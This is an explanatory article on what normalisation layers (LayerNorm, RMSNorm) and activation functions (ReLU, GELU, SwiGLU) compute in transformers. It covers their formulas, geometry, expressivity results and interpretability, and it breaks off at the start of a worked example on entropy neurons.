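# What Normalisation Layers and Activation Functions Compute in Transformers

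## Normalisation layers and activation functions in a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs probabilities for the next token. Most of the arithmetic in between is matrix multiplication. The best-known exception is attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Two smaller exceptions are normalisation layers, which rescale the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each token, and activation functions, which transform individual numbers nonlinearly inside the network's feed-forward layers.

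### One token's path through the network

The network first looks the token up in a table, the embedding, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries and vectors of 8,192 numbers, according to Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*. The token's vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token. Every later layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

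The rest of the network is one block repeated many times. Most current models use an arrangement known as pre-norm, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write out step by step. For a token whose vector is $x$:

1. A normalisation layer makes a rescaled copy of $x$. The stream itself keeps the original.
2. Attention compares this copy with the copies belonging to earlier tokens, gives each token a weight, and outputs a weighted sum of information from all of them.
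3. The block adds that output to $x$. Call the result $u$.
4. Another normalisation layer makes a rescaled copy of $u$.
5. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the block, transforms the copy. It handles each token separately.
6. The block adds the MLP's output to $u$, and the sum goes on to the next block.

In symbols:

$$u = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x' = u + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(u))$$

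After the last block, a final normalisation layer rescales the stream. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, then turns the resulting vector into one score, or logit, for each entry. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. If the current token is "Barack", the logit for "Obama" should be high.

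Transformers differ in where they normalise. The original transformer normalised the residual stream itself, after each addition. Among the open models that *LayerRoPE* (2026) examines, GPT-OSS, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen3 normalise before each layer, Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalise both before and after, and OLMo 2 normalises only after.

### The formulas for normalisation

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that early transformers adopted. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$:

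$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to prevent division by zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square alone:

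$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Across translation, image and question-answering models, they found quality comparable to LayerNorm's and running times 7% to 64% shorter.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm give different outputs for the vector (1, 1, 7, 7), even with gain 1 and bias 0 in both cases. The vector's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). Its root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). The divisor, 3 for LayerNorm and 5 for RMSNorm, is the normalisation scale. The network computes it separately for every token at every normalisation layer. The gain and bias stay fixed after training, and an engineer can absorb them into the neighbouring weight matrices, a step called folding.

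### The formulas for MLPs

A plain MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The numbers in the middle are the hidden units, or neurons, and there are typically three or four times as many of them as entries in the residual stream. Three activation functions matter for what follows: ReLU, GELU and SiLU (also called Swish). ReLU has been in common use the longest. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed GELU as a smooth variant of ReLU and also tried SiLU. In the formulas, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

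| Function | Formula | $z=-3$ | $z=-1$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | $z/(1+e^{-z})$ | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

All three pass large positive numbers through nearly unchanged and flatten large negative ones towards zero. They differ mostly in the region around zero.

Most current models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden unit is the product of two linear readings of the input. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a family of these. The member that caught on is SwiGLU, which passes one of the two readings through SiLU before multiplying:

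$$\text{SwiGLU-MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

GeGLU uses GELU in place of SiLU. A bilinear MLP has no activation function, so each hidden unit is the product of two linear projections of the input.

*Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the open-weight families that use RMSNorm, and describes it as the norm for such models since 2023. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma uses GeGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). These designs are still changing. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses a variant that almost matches SwiGLU near zero but levels off at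 large values. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot made the change because activations were growing uncontrollably at that size. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 also departs from the plain running sum, with each layer drawing selectively on earlier layers.

Much of the experimental work on removing these components uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 is pre-norm, with LayerNorm and plain GELU MLPs. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds it structurally close to models from 2024 and 2025, which is some reason to expect findings about GPT-2 to apply to them. However, results for GELU MLPs may not hold for gated ones.

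### Why designers added them

Normalisation was introduced to make training faster and more stable. Ba and colleagues worked mainly on recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes a sequence one step at a time, in which signals tend to grow or shrink at every step. In transformers, the placement of the normalisation layer matters a great deal. Xiong and colleagues trained the original arrangement, with normalisation after each addition, on German-to-English translation. With the usual warm-up, a period in which weight updates grow slowly from near zero, the model scored around 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Without warm-up it scored only 8.45. They traced the problem to very large gradients (the signals that determine how training changes each weight) near the output of a newly initialised network. Pre-norm models had well-behaved gradients and could be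 trained without warm-up.

Activation functions have a different justification. Without one, an MLP's two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, so the hidden layer would add nothing. However many such layers are stacked, the result is only what Hendrycks and Gimpel call "a deep linear classifier".

Neither reason explains what a trained model uses these components for. The stability argument is about gradients. A trained model computes no gradients when it produces an answer, but it still performs the division for every token. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe the role of normalisation at inference as "poorly understood". The expressive power argument shows that a network needs some nonlinearity, but not that every MLP in a trained transformer makes much use of its own. Attention and normalisation are nonlinear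 too, so a transformer whose MLPs were all single matrices would still not be a linear function of its input. There is also no agreed explanation for why the gated forms work better than the plain ones. Shazeer offered "no explanation" and credited divine benevolence, and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still treats the question as largely open.

### Why linearity matters for taking a model apart

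A map $f$ is linear if $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$ and $f(ca) = c\,f(a)$ for any vectors $a$, $b$ and any number $c$. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear. Adding a constant vector afterwards makes the map no longer strictly linear, but the constant is the same for every input and causes little trouble in practice.

The property is valuable to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal arithmetic. Suppose the final normalisation layer did nothing. The logits would then be the unembedding matrix $W_U$ times the residual stream, and since the stream is a sum, the logits would split into a sum as well:

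$$W_U(e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + \dots) = W_U e + W_U a_1 + W_U m_1 + W_U a_2 + \dots$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_1$ the output of the first attention layer, $m_1$ that of the first MLP, and so on. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the score for "Obama", and the contributions add up exactly to the total. Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea between layers. Multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix, and the product describes the direct connection between them, no matter how many layers lie in between.

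Normalisation makes it hard to separate the components' contributions in this way. RMSNorm turns the earlier vector (1, 1, 7, 7) into (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). If some component had written 1s in place of the 7s, the root mean square would fall from 5 to 1, and the output would be (1, 1, 1, 1). The first entry would be five times larger even though no component had changed what it wrote there. Activation functions cause a similar problem. If one component contributes −2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes 3, the neuron outputs 1, but the same contributions taken separately would give 0 and 3. There is no unique way to divide the 1 between them.

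Elhage and colleagues avoided both difficulties by studying small attention-only models and leaving normalisation out of the equations, because it is linear apart from a variable scaling. They conceded that the same treatment does not extend through an MLP with GELU. So it matters in practice how much of the nonlinearity in a real model affects its output. The two questions about each layer are what it computes and whether something simpler could replace it.

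### How to test a simpler substitute

Researchers usually score a language model by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability it gives to the correct next token. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.10 on the held-out web text that Baroni and colleagues used, which is a perplexity of about 22. Increasing the loss by 0.03 raises perplexity by about 3%.

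Ablation, the crudest experiment on a component, replaces its output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see what changes. This shows whether the component matters at all. Replacing the component with a simpler one can show which of its properties matter. If a model's performance gets worse when an MLP's output is made constant, but barely changes when a fixed matrix replaces the MLP, then the MLP matters but its nonlinearity mostly does not.

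Experimenters run the substitution in three ways, and the results answer different questions.

**Swapping the layer in a trained model** means replacing it with a substitute, leaving all the other weights unchanged, and measuring the loss. This is the most direct test of whether the trained model depends on whatever the substitute lacks. A small rise in loss is strong evidence that it does not. A large rise is harder to interpret, because the later layers were trained on the original layer's exact outputs, and errors from several substitutes can compound. Baroni and colleagues, who replace each token's standard deviation with a fixed average, report that doing this throughout GPT-2 at once damages the model irreparably.

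**Swapping the layer and fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, usually on far less data than the original training used. Fine-tuning after swapping out a layer tests whether some nearby set of weights can do the job without it. Baroni and colleagues removed GPT-2's normalisation layers one at a time, fine-tuning in between. The largest model ended with a loss of 2.399 on a filtered collection of mixed text, compared with 2.374 for the original. Because fine-tuning itself shifts the loss, they also trained a control for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact, and its loss was 2.382. Even when a model does well without the layer, the original may still have used it, and fine-tuning may have found another way to get the same effect.

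**Training with the substitute from the start.** Shazeer compared activation functions this way, training otherwise matched models, each with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder, to fill in missing stretches of text. The log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.648 with the bilinear form. Repeated shorter runs of the same design varied by 0.01 or less. The bilinear form, which has no activation function, therefore beat ReLU and GELU and fell only slightly short of SwiGLU. Such results are good evidence of what training can achieve with a given design, but poor evidence about any existing model, since two networks can reach the same loss in different ways. Failure is also ambiguous, because a design may be capable of the task but hard to train, as is clearly the case for models without normalisation. Baroni and colleagues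 cite toy language models that Nabeshima trained without it in 2024, but they expect that approach to work only at small scale.

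## What normalisation does to a vector and what it can compute

Each step in the LayerNorm formula has a geometric meaning if we picture a token's vector as an arrow in d-dimensional space. This picture shows which information about the vector a normalisation layer removes. It also separates the division, which is the only nonlinear step, from several linear steps that an engineer can move elsewhere. Researchers have proved a good deal about what the division could compute, mostly for hand-built or very small networks. Their results are evidence of what a transformer could do with its normalisation layers, but only weak evidence of what language models do.

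### LayerNorm as projection, scaling and stretching

The vector (2, 0, −1, 3) has mean 1, so subtracting the mean gives (1, −1, −2, 2). Dividing this by the standard deviation, √2.5 ≈ 1.58, gives about (0.63, −0.63, −1.26, 1.26).

Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones vector, (1, 1, 1, 1). Every entry of that component equals the mean, which is 1 in the example, so here the component is (1, 1, 1, 1) itself. The remainder is perpendicular to the all-ones vector, which means its entries sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then fixes the length. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) points out that a centred vector's length is always √d times its standard deviation, so after the division every vector has length √d. In the example, d is 4 and the output has length 2.

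After centring and rescaling, only the direction of the centred vector is left, and the possible outputs form a sphere inside the (d−1)-dimensional space perpendicular to the all-ones vector. The learned gain γ then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and the bias β shifts the result. Riechers (2024) showed in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* that this turns the sphere into an ellipsoid centred on β and usually tilts the subspace containing it. If no gain is zero, every output is perpendicular to the vector of reciprocals (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d) once β is subtracted. One direction therefore still carries no information, but it is usually no longer the all-ones direction.

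LayerNorm's output therefore stays the same when every entry of the input is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it. Multiplying the example by 10 gives (20, 0, −10, 30), whose mean of 10 and standard deviation of 15.8 are also ten times the original values, so the output doesn't change. Adding 5 to every entry of the original vector gives (7, 5, 4, 8), with mean 6, and subtracting the mean gives (1, −1, −2, 2) again. RMSNorm's output is also unchanged by the multiplication, but adding 5 changes it from (1.07, 0, −0.53, 1.60) to (1.13, 0.81, 0.64, 1.29).

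The small constant ε under the square root makes the invariance to multiplication slightly inexact. Its default value in PyTorch, the most common software for building these models, is 0.00001. It changes the output for the example vector by about two parts in a million, but a vector with a standard deviation of 0.001 would come out at only 30% of the full length. Riechers therefore describes the outputs as lying inside the ellipsoid, typically very close to its surface.

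*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of information irreversible and contrasts LayerNorm with batch normalisation, an older method common in image models. Batch normalisation computes a mean and standard deviation for each coordinate over many examples and fixes them after training. Its learned gain and bias can therefore undo the operation completely if that helps. LayerNorm computes a new mean and scale for every token, so no fixed gain or bias can restore them.

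In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream keeps the original vector, but each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding receives a normalised copy, so none of them receives the vector's length directly. The length still has an indirect effect, because when a layer adds a vector of fixed size to the stream, it rotates a short stream vector more than a long one.

### Folding everything except the division

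In matrix form, with **1** for the all-ones vector and I for the identity matrix, LayerNorm is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)x + \beta$$

The matrix in large brackets subtracts the mean, and diag(γ), which has the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, multiplies each entry by its gain. Both are the same for every token. So is β. The next layer always begins by multiplying by some matrix W, often followed by adding a constant b, which gives

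$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\Big[W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)\Big]x + (W\beta + b)$$

An engineer can multiply out the square bracket once, store the result in place of W, and store Wβ + b in place of b. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding, and the normalisation layer then only has to divide by σ(x). The same folding works for an attention layer's query, key and value matrices, and for the unembedding matrix at the end of the network.

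The remaining step, x/σ(x), is nonlinear, since doubling x leaves the result unchanged. But the nonlinearity is unusually restricted, because the layer divides all d entries by the same number. If σ(x) were the same for every token, the whole layer would be linear.

### Whether trained models need the mean subtraction

LayerNorm removes a vector's component along the all-ones direction, which depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Gupta and colleagues found no justification for this step in the original LayerNorm paper or in later work. They reasoned that it would be worthwhile only if models built up a large component along that direction, and checked whether models do.

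One study ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the all-ones vector and the residual stream just before each normalisation layer. Five of the models use LayerNorm (GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B) and two use RMSNorm (Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). In every model except GPT-2 XL, the angle averaged 90 degrees with very little spread, so mean subtraction would remove almost nothing.

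Gupta and colleagues also trained pairs of GPT-2-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, identical except that one of each pair used LayerNorm and the other RMSNorm. In both kinds of model, the angle stayed at about 90 degrees throughout training. The angles to two randomly chosen vectors were also about 90 degrees. They conclude that the mean subtraction is unnecessary and recommend RMSNorm.

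Right angles are not very surprising here, because in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the four larger models, two random directions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. The measurements therefore suggest that these models don't treat the all-ones direction differently from any other. This is expected for the LayerNorm models, since no layer could read anything stored along that direction. The Llama models are better evidence, because they could have used the direction and show no sign of favouring it. Skipping mean subtraction would also have little effect at such angles, since removing the all-ones component from a vector at 85 degrees to that direction shortens the vector by only 0.4%. However, the study measured angles rather than losses, and it included no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

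The GPT-2 exception is awkward because much of the work on removing normalisation uses GPT-2. In these models, subtracting the mean does change the vector, so simply deleting that step from the trained model would change the outputs.

### Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm exactly

There is a way to drop the mean subtraction even when the mean is not zero, by moving it into the layers that write to the stream. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, a paper from May 2026, give a general test for when this works. Suppose a matrix W with m rows produces the vector that LayerNorm will read. Replace it with

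$$V = \Big(I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)W$$

which amounts to subtracting from each column its own mean. Every column of V then sums to zero, so every output of V has mean zero, whatever the input. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 0) becomes the matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Given the input (2, 1), the first produces (4, 6) and the second (−1, 1), which is (4, 6) minus its mean. LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree on vectors with mean zero, so RMSNorm can take over.

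To decide whether a LayerNorm qualifies, Guo and colleagues trace its input backwards through the network. When they reach a linear layer, they centre its weights as above and stop. They continue past multiplication by a single number, because a zero mean stays zero. At an addition they follow every branch, because a sum has mean zero if each part does. A branch that ends in a function like ReLU fails the test unless an engineer adds an explicit centring step after that function.

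GPT-2's residual stream can easily be given a mean of zero at every token without changing the model's predictions. The stream is a sum of embeddings and layer outputs, and each layer output comes from a matrix and a bias vector, so centring the embeddings, matrices and bias vectors makes the stream's mean zero. The predictions stay the same because every component that uses the stream first applies LayerNorm, which would have subtracted the mean anyway.

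Guo and colleagues found that every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, OPT, BLOOM, Phi and the image model ViT can be replaced by RMSNorm. The converted language models ran 2% to 12% faster and gave identical outputs. The two are often not equivalent during training, because many transformers use dropout, which sets random entries to zero and so changes the mean.

Their results leave some doubt about whether centring helps during training. In small image classifiers, LayerNorm kept the size of the final layer's input within a narrower range than RMSNorm, and plain RMSNorm lagged on a small translation task. But when they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model, plain RMSNorm finished with a slightly lower test loss than LayerNorm (0.2526 against 0.2553).

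In a trained GPT-2, LayerNorm is RMSNorm plus a linear step that can be folded into the other weights, so experiments on the division in GPT-2 test the same operation that Llama performs.

### The division as an activation function

Suppose a vector has just two entries, a variable t and the constant 1, which a bias in the previous layer can supply. Its length is √(t²+1). Scaling it to length 1 gives

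$$\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+1}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{t^2+1}}\right)$$

| $t$ | $t/\sqrt{t^2+1}$ | $1/\sqrt{t^2+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.894 | 0.447 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.447 |

The first output approximates the sign function, approaching −1 for large negative t and 1 for large positive t. The second is close to 1 when t is near 0 and falls towards 0 as t moves far from 0 in either direction. No linear map, even with a constant added, could produce the second column, because a map that gave 0.447 at both −2 and 2 would also give 0.447 at 0.

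RMSNorm computes exactly these functions, multiplied by √2, which the next matrix can absorb. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so with the two entries t and 1, its output depends only on the sign of t − 1. The four-entry vector (t, 1, −t, −1) avoids this because its mean is already zero.

*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post by Eric Winsor for the AI safety company Conjecture, explores the geometry of these functions. Winsor starts with points spread evenly around a circle and combines normalisation with two simple linear operations. In the first, which he calls stretching, he multiplies one coordinate by a number and normalises. With a factor of 5, most points bunch at the left and right ends of the circle. The same multiplication sharpens the sign function above. At t = 0.2 the first output rises from 0.196 to 0.707, and at t = 2 it rises from 0.894 to 0.995.

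The second operation is a shift. Suppose the circle is moved two units to the right and then normalised. The rightmost point (1, 0) moves to (3, 0), and normalising returns it to (1, 0). The leftmost point (−1, 0) moves to (1, 0), which already has length 1, so it stays there. The top point (0, 1) moves to (2, 1) and then to about (0.89, 0.45). The leftmost and rightmost points now coincide, while the points between them land elsewhere. Winsor calls this folding and compares it to taking an absolute value. If the coordinate represented temperature, stretching would separate hot from cold, and folding would separate both extremes from ordinary temperatures.

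Winsor then trained small networks with normalisation as their only nonlinearity. One had to separate two interlocking spirals using two normalisation steps and layers three units wide. By the last step it had rearranged the points into a cap of one class surrounded by a ring of the other, which a flat plane can nearly separate. A deeper network did the same for a sphere cut into eight parts, with neighbouring parts in opposite classes. Gradient descent can therefore find folding solutions when it has no other nonlinearity to use. Language models also have nonlinearities in their MLPs and attention. According to a comment under the post, little is known about what LayerNorm does in full-scale models.

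### How much a network of linear layers and LayerNorm can represent

*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this sort of folding to prove that, for any m distinct points and any assignment of two labels to them, some network built only from linear layers and LayerNorm classifies every point correctly. The network needs only three units per layer, and the number of LayerNorm layers grows at most in proportion to m.

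The simplest example is XOR, the standard problem that no linear classifier can solve. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. The construction goes as follows:

1. Rotate the points by 45 degrees. The first class now has horizontal coordinate 0, and the second has −0.71 and 0.71.
2. Replace every vertical coordinate with the constant 0.5.
3. Scale each point to length 1. The vertical coordinate becomes 1 for the first class and 0.58 for both members of the second.

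A threshold on the vertical coordinate finishes the job. The normalisation has acted as the detector of extreme values from the table.

The proof places all m points on a line and folds it repeatedly. Each fold is centred halfway between the leftmost point and the nearest point to its right with the same label, so that the two merge. Every point between them has the opposite label, so any of those that merge with each other also share a label. Points further to the right have no mirror image to merge with. Each fold leaves at least one fewer distinct point, and the process takes at most m − 2 folds. Problems with more than two labels need an extra step to prevent points from different classes from merging, and at most 2m LayerNorm layers.

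Ni and colleagues also trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the labels were assigned at random, a linear classifier fit 18.5% of the training images, while linear layers with LayerNorm fit 55.9%. With batch normalisation instead of LayerNorm, the linear layers did no better than the linear classifier. Trained on the true labels, an image network with LayerNorm and no activation functions reached 62.9% test accuracy. Applying the normalisation separately to small groups of channels raised this to 86.7%.

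The theorem is a very weak guide to language models, because it concerns memorising a finite set of points and requires more depth as the set grows. Ni and colleagues prove that a three-unit-wide network with L LayerNorm layers can realise every two-way labelling of some set of L + 2 points. GPT-2 Small has 25 normalisation layers, which would guarantee only 27 points. Ni and colleagues call their bounds "very loose". The theorem does show that normalisation can compute something of interest.

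### Comparing numbers and counting

Theorists who build transformers by hand to prove what the architecture can do have found more specific uses for the division, though it sometimes interferes with their constructions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, suggests storing true and false as the pairs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which have the same mean and variance, so that LayerNorm leaves truth values unchanged. The collection also uses LayerNorm to amplify weak signals.

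*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses normalisation to test whether two numbers are equal. Attention takes averages, so a transformer that counts something tends to get the count divided by the number of tokens so far. A count of 3 appears as 0.3 at the tenth token and 0.15 at the twentieth. If each token also stores 1 divided by its position, the pairs are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These point in the same direction, so scaling either to length 1 gives about (0.95, 0.32). In general, the scaled vector depends only on the count. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if their counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can look up an earlier token with a matching count.

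Merrill and Sabharwal call this device the layer-norm hash and use it to prove that a transformer allowed to write out enough intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For the proof, they let each layer select a few entries of the stream and normalise only those, whereas standard transformers normalise the whole vector at once.

Counting itself can become easier or harder with normalisation, depending on where the layer sits. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, study a single attention layer that must report how many spaces a text of up to L characters contains. With normalisation after the attention, the vector for a count of n is in effect a scaled copy of (ωn, 1), where ω is a small constant set by the weights. The count has become an angle, arctan(ωn). A linear readout recovers

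$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2n^2}}$$

With ω = 0.001, a count of 50 comes out as 49.94, which rounds correctly, but a count of 1,000 comes out as 707. Reducing ω extends the range of counts that round correctly, but requires larger weights to magnify the small differences between angles.

Shaffy and colleagues worked out how large the weights must become as L grows, for a model of fixed width. Without normalisation, the largest weight vector must grow in proportion to L. Normalising after attention raises this to $L^{3/2}$, but adding a learned gain lowers it to $L^{3/4}$, because the gain and the readout can share the magnification. If the normalisation comes before attention and has no gain or bias, no weights suffice beyond a certain length. These rates apply to one small architecture with no MLP and no residual connection, and they describe the best possible weights, which training may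 not find.

### Which tokens attention can select

Brody and colleagues studied how normalisation affects the attention layer that follows it. Attention scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector with that token's key, and gives the most weight to the token with the highest score. In their analysis, the key is the normalised vector itself, and the attention matrices are part of the query.

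Centring makes it easy to attend to every token equally. It makes all the keys perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so a query pointing along that vector gives each key a score of zero, and the attention layer takes a plain average. To test whether a model would learn to use this, Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with vectors of only 8 entries to report the most frequent symbol in a sequence. With centring, the model learned to point its queries along the all-ones vector and solved the task in a third of the training steps it needed without centring.

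Scaling solves a different problem, which is that some keys can't get the highest score for any query. For example, among the keys (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, −4) and (1, 1), the last lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so no query can score it highest. The query (1, 1) points in the same direction as this key but gives it a score of 2 and the first two keys 4. After the keys are scaled to length 1, the same query gives it 1.41 and the first two keys 1. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, where no point is inside the shape formed by the others, so every distinct key can get the highest score for some query.

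Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2-style model, again with vectors of 8 entries, on Wikipedia text. Without scaling, the loss was higher and between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer were impossible to select, compared with none with scaling.

They acknowledge that both effects show up mainly in small models. As the number of dimensions grows, a key becomes less likely to fall inside the shape formed by the others. A wide model can also average in other ways, and an ordinary linear layer can do the centring if it is useful. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that models thousands of entries wide do nothing special with the all-ones direction.

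### Learning the power method

Most of the results so far show that suitable weights exist, but *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, June 2026) proves that training finds a particular algorithm that relies on normalisation. The task is to find the leading principal component of a set of data vectors, roughly the direction in which they are most spread out. The power method, a classical way to do this, starts with a random vector a, then repeatedly multiplies it by XXᵀ and rescales it to length 1, where X is the matrix whose columns are the data vectors.

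Their model applies one attention layer over and over (hence "looped"), with the softmax removed so that attention without normalisation would involve only multiplication and addition. Its normalisation has no mean subtraction, so it is RMSNorm up to a constant factor. During training each pass through the layer comes to compute

$$a \;\mapsto\; \frac{a + \rho\,XX^\top a}{\lVert a + \rho\,XX^\top a\rVert}$$

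for some number ρ that the weights determine. The first a comes from the residual connection and is not part of the power method. Training makes ρ grow without limit, until that term is negligible and each pass performs one step of the power method. The loss rewards only a correct final answer. Nothing in it refers to the power method.

The division makes this possible because it keeps the output at length 1 however large ρ becomes. Without it, a large ρ would produce very large outputs. Wu and colleagues show that an unnormalised layer settles at a finite ρ even when they train it directly on the correct result of each step, so part of the residual term always remains. The layer still approaches the right answer when looped, but more slowly. If the two largest eigenvalues of XXᵀ are λ₁ and λ₂, each pass multiplies the error by roughly (1 + ρλ₂)/(1 + ρλ₁) without normalisation, compared with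 λ₂/λ₁ with it. With eigenvalues 4 and 2 and ρ = 0.25, these factors are 0.75 and 0.5, so after ten passes about 6% of the error would remain without normalisation and 0.1% with it.

The theorems assume randomly rotated data and carefully chosen initial weights. The accompanying experiments used data vectors with 16 entries. The model has no MLPs, so it could not have learned to use another nonlinear function for the same computation.

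### The effect of width

There is a simple reason to expect less bending from normalisation in a language model than in these examples. In the table above, the variable t shared its vector with a single constant. In GPT-2 Small it would share it with 767 other entries. If the rest of the vector has length r, the output for t is proportional to

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + r^2}}$$

which is almost a straight line until t is comparable to r. Suppose each of the other entries is about 1 in size, so that r is about 28. At t = 2 the output then differs from the straight line by about a quarter of one per cent. To reach the bend that the table shows at t = 2, the entry would have to be about 55, twice the length of everything else combined.

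A wide model could get round this by concentrating most of the vector's length in a few entries or directions. It could also use the scale itself, since anything that lengthens the vector shrinks every other component's share of the output. Whether a given model does either has to be tested on that model. Experiments have found at least one use of the scale, in entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model's predictions are mainly by changing the final normalisation scale.

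## How trained models use the normalisation scale

Some neurons and coordinates in trained language models are large enough to change the length of the whole residual vector, and therefore the normalisation scale. The clearest cases involve the final normalisation layer. Very large values also appear earlier in the network. There is good evidence that these depend on normalisation, but researchers disagree about what they are for.

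### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found entropy neurons while looking for neurons with unusually large weights. Training normally includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight, so a neuron should keep large weights only if they help reduce the loss. In one GPT-2 Medium model, a last-layer neuron had the 15th-largest weights in the network. Yet the vector it adds to the residual stream changes all the logits by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect on the probabilities. With no later layers, the only other way it could affect the output was through the final LayerNorm.

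Suppose, for example, that the final residual vector has four entries, and the unembedding turns the first three into logits for three words and ignores the fourth. Without the neuron, the vector is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the logits are (2, 1, 0). When the neuron writes 3.87 into the fourth entry, the vector's length rises from √5 to √20, so the normalisation scale doubles and the logits halve to (1, 0.5, 0).

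| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
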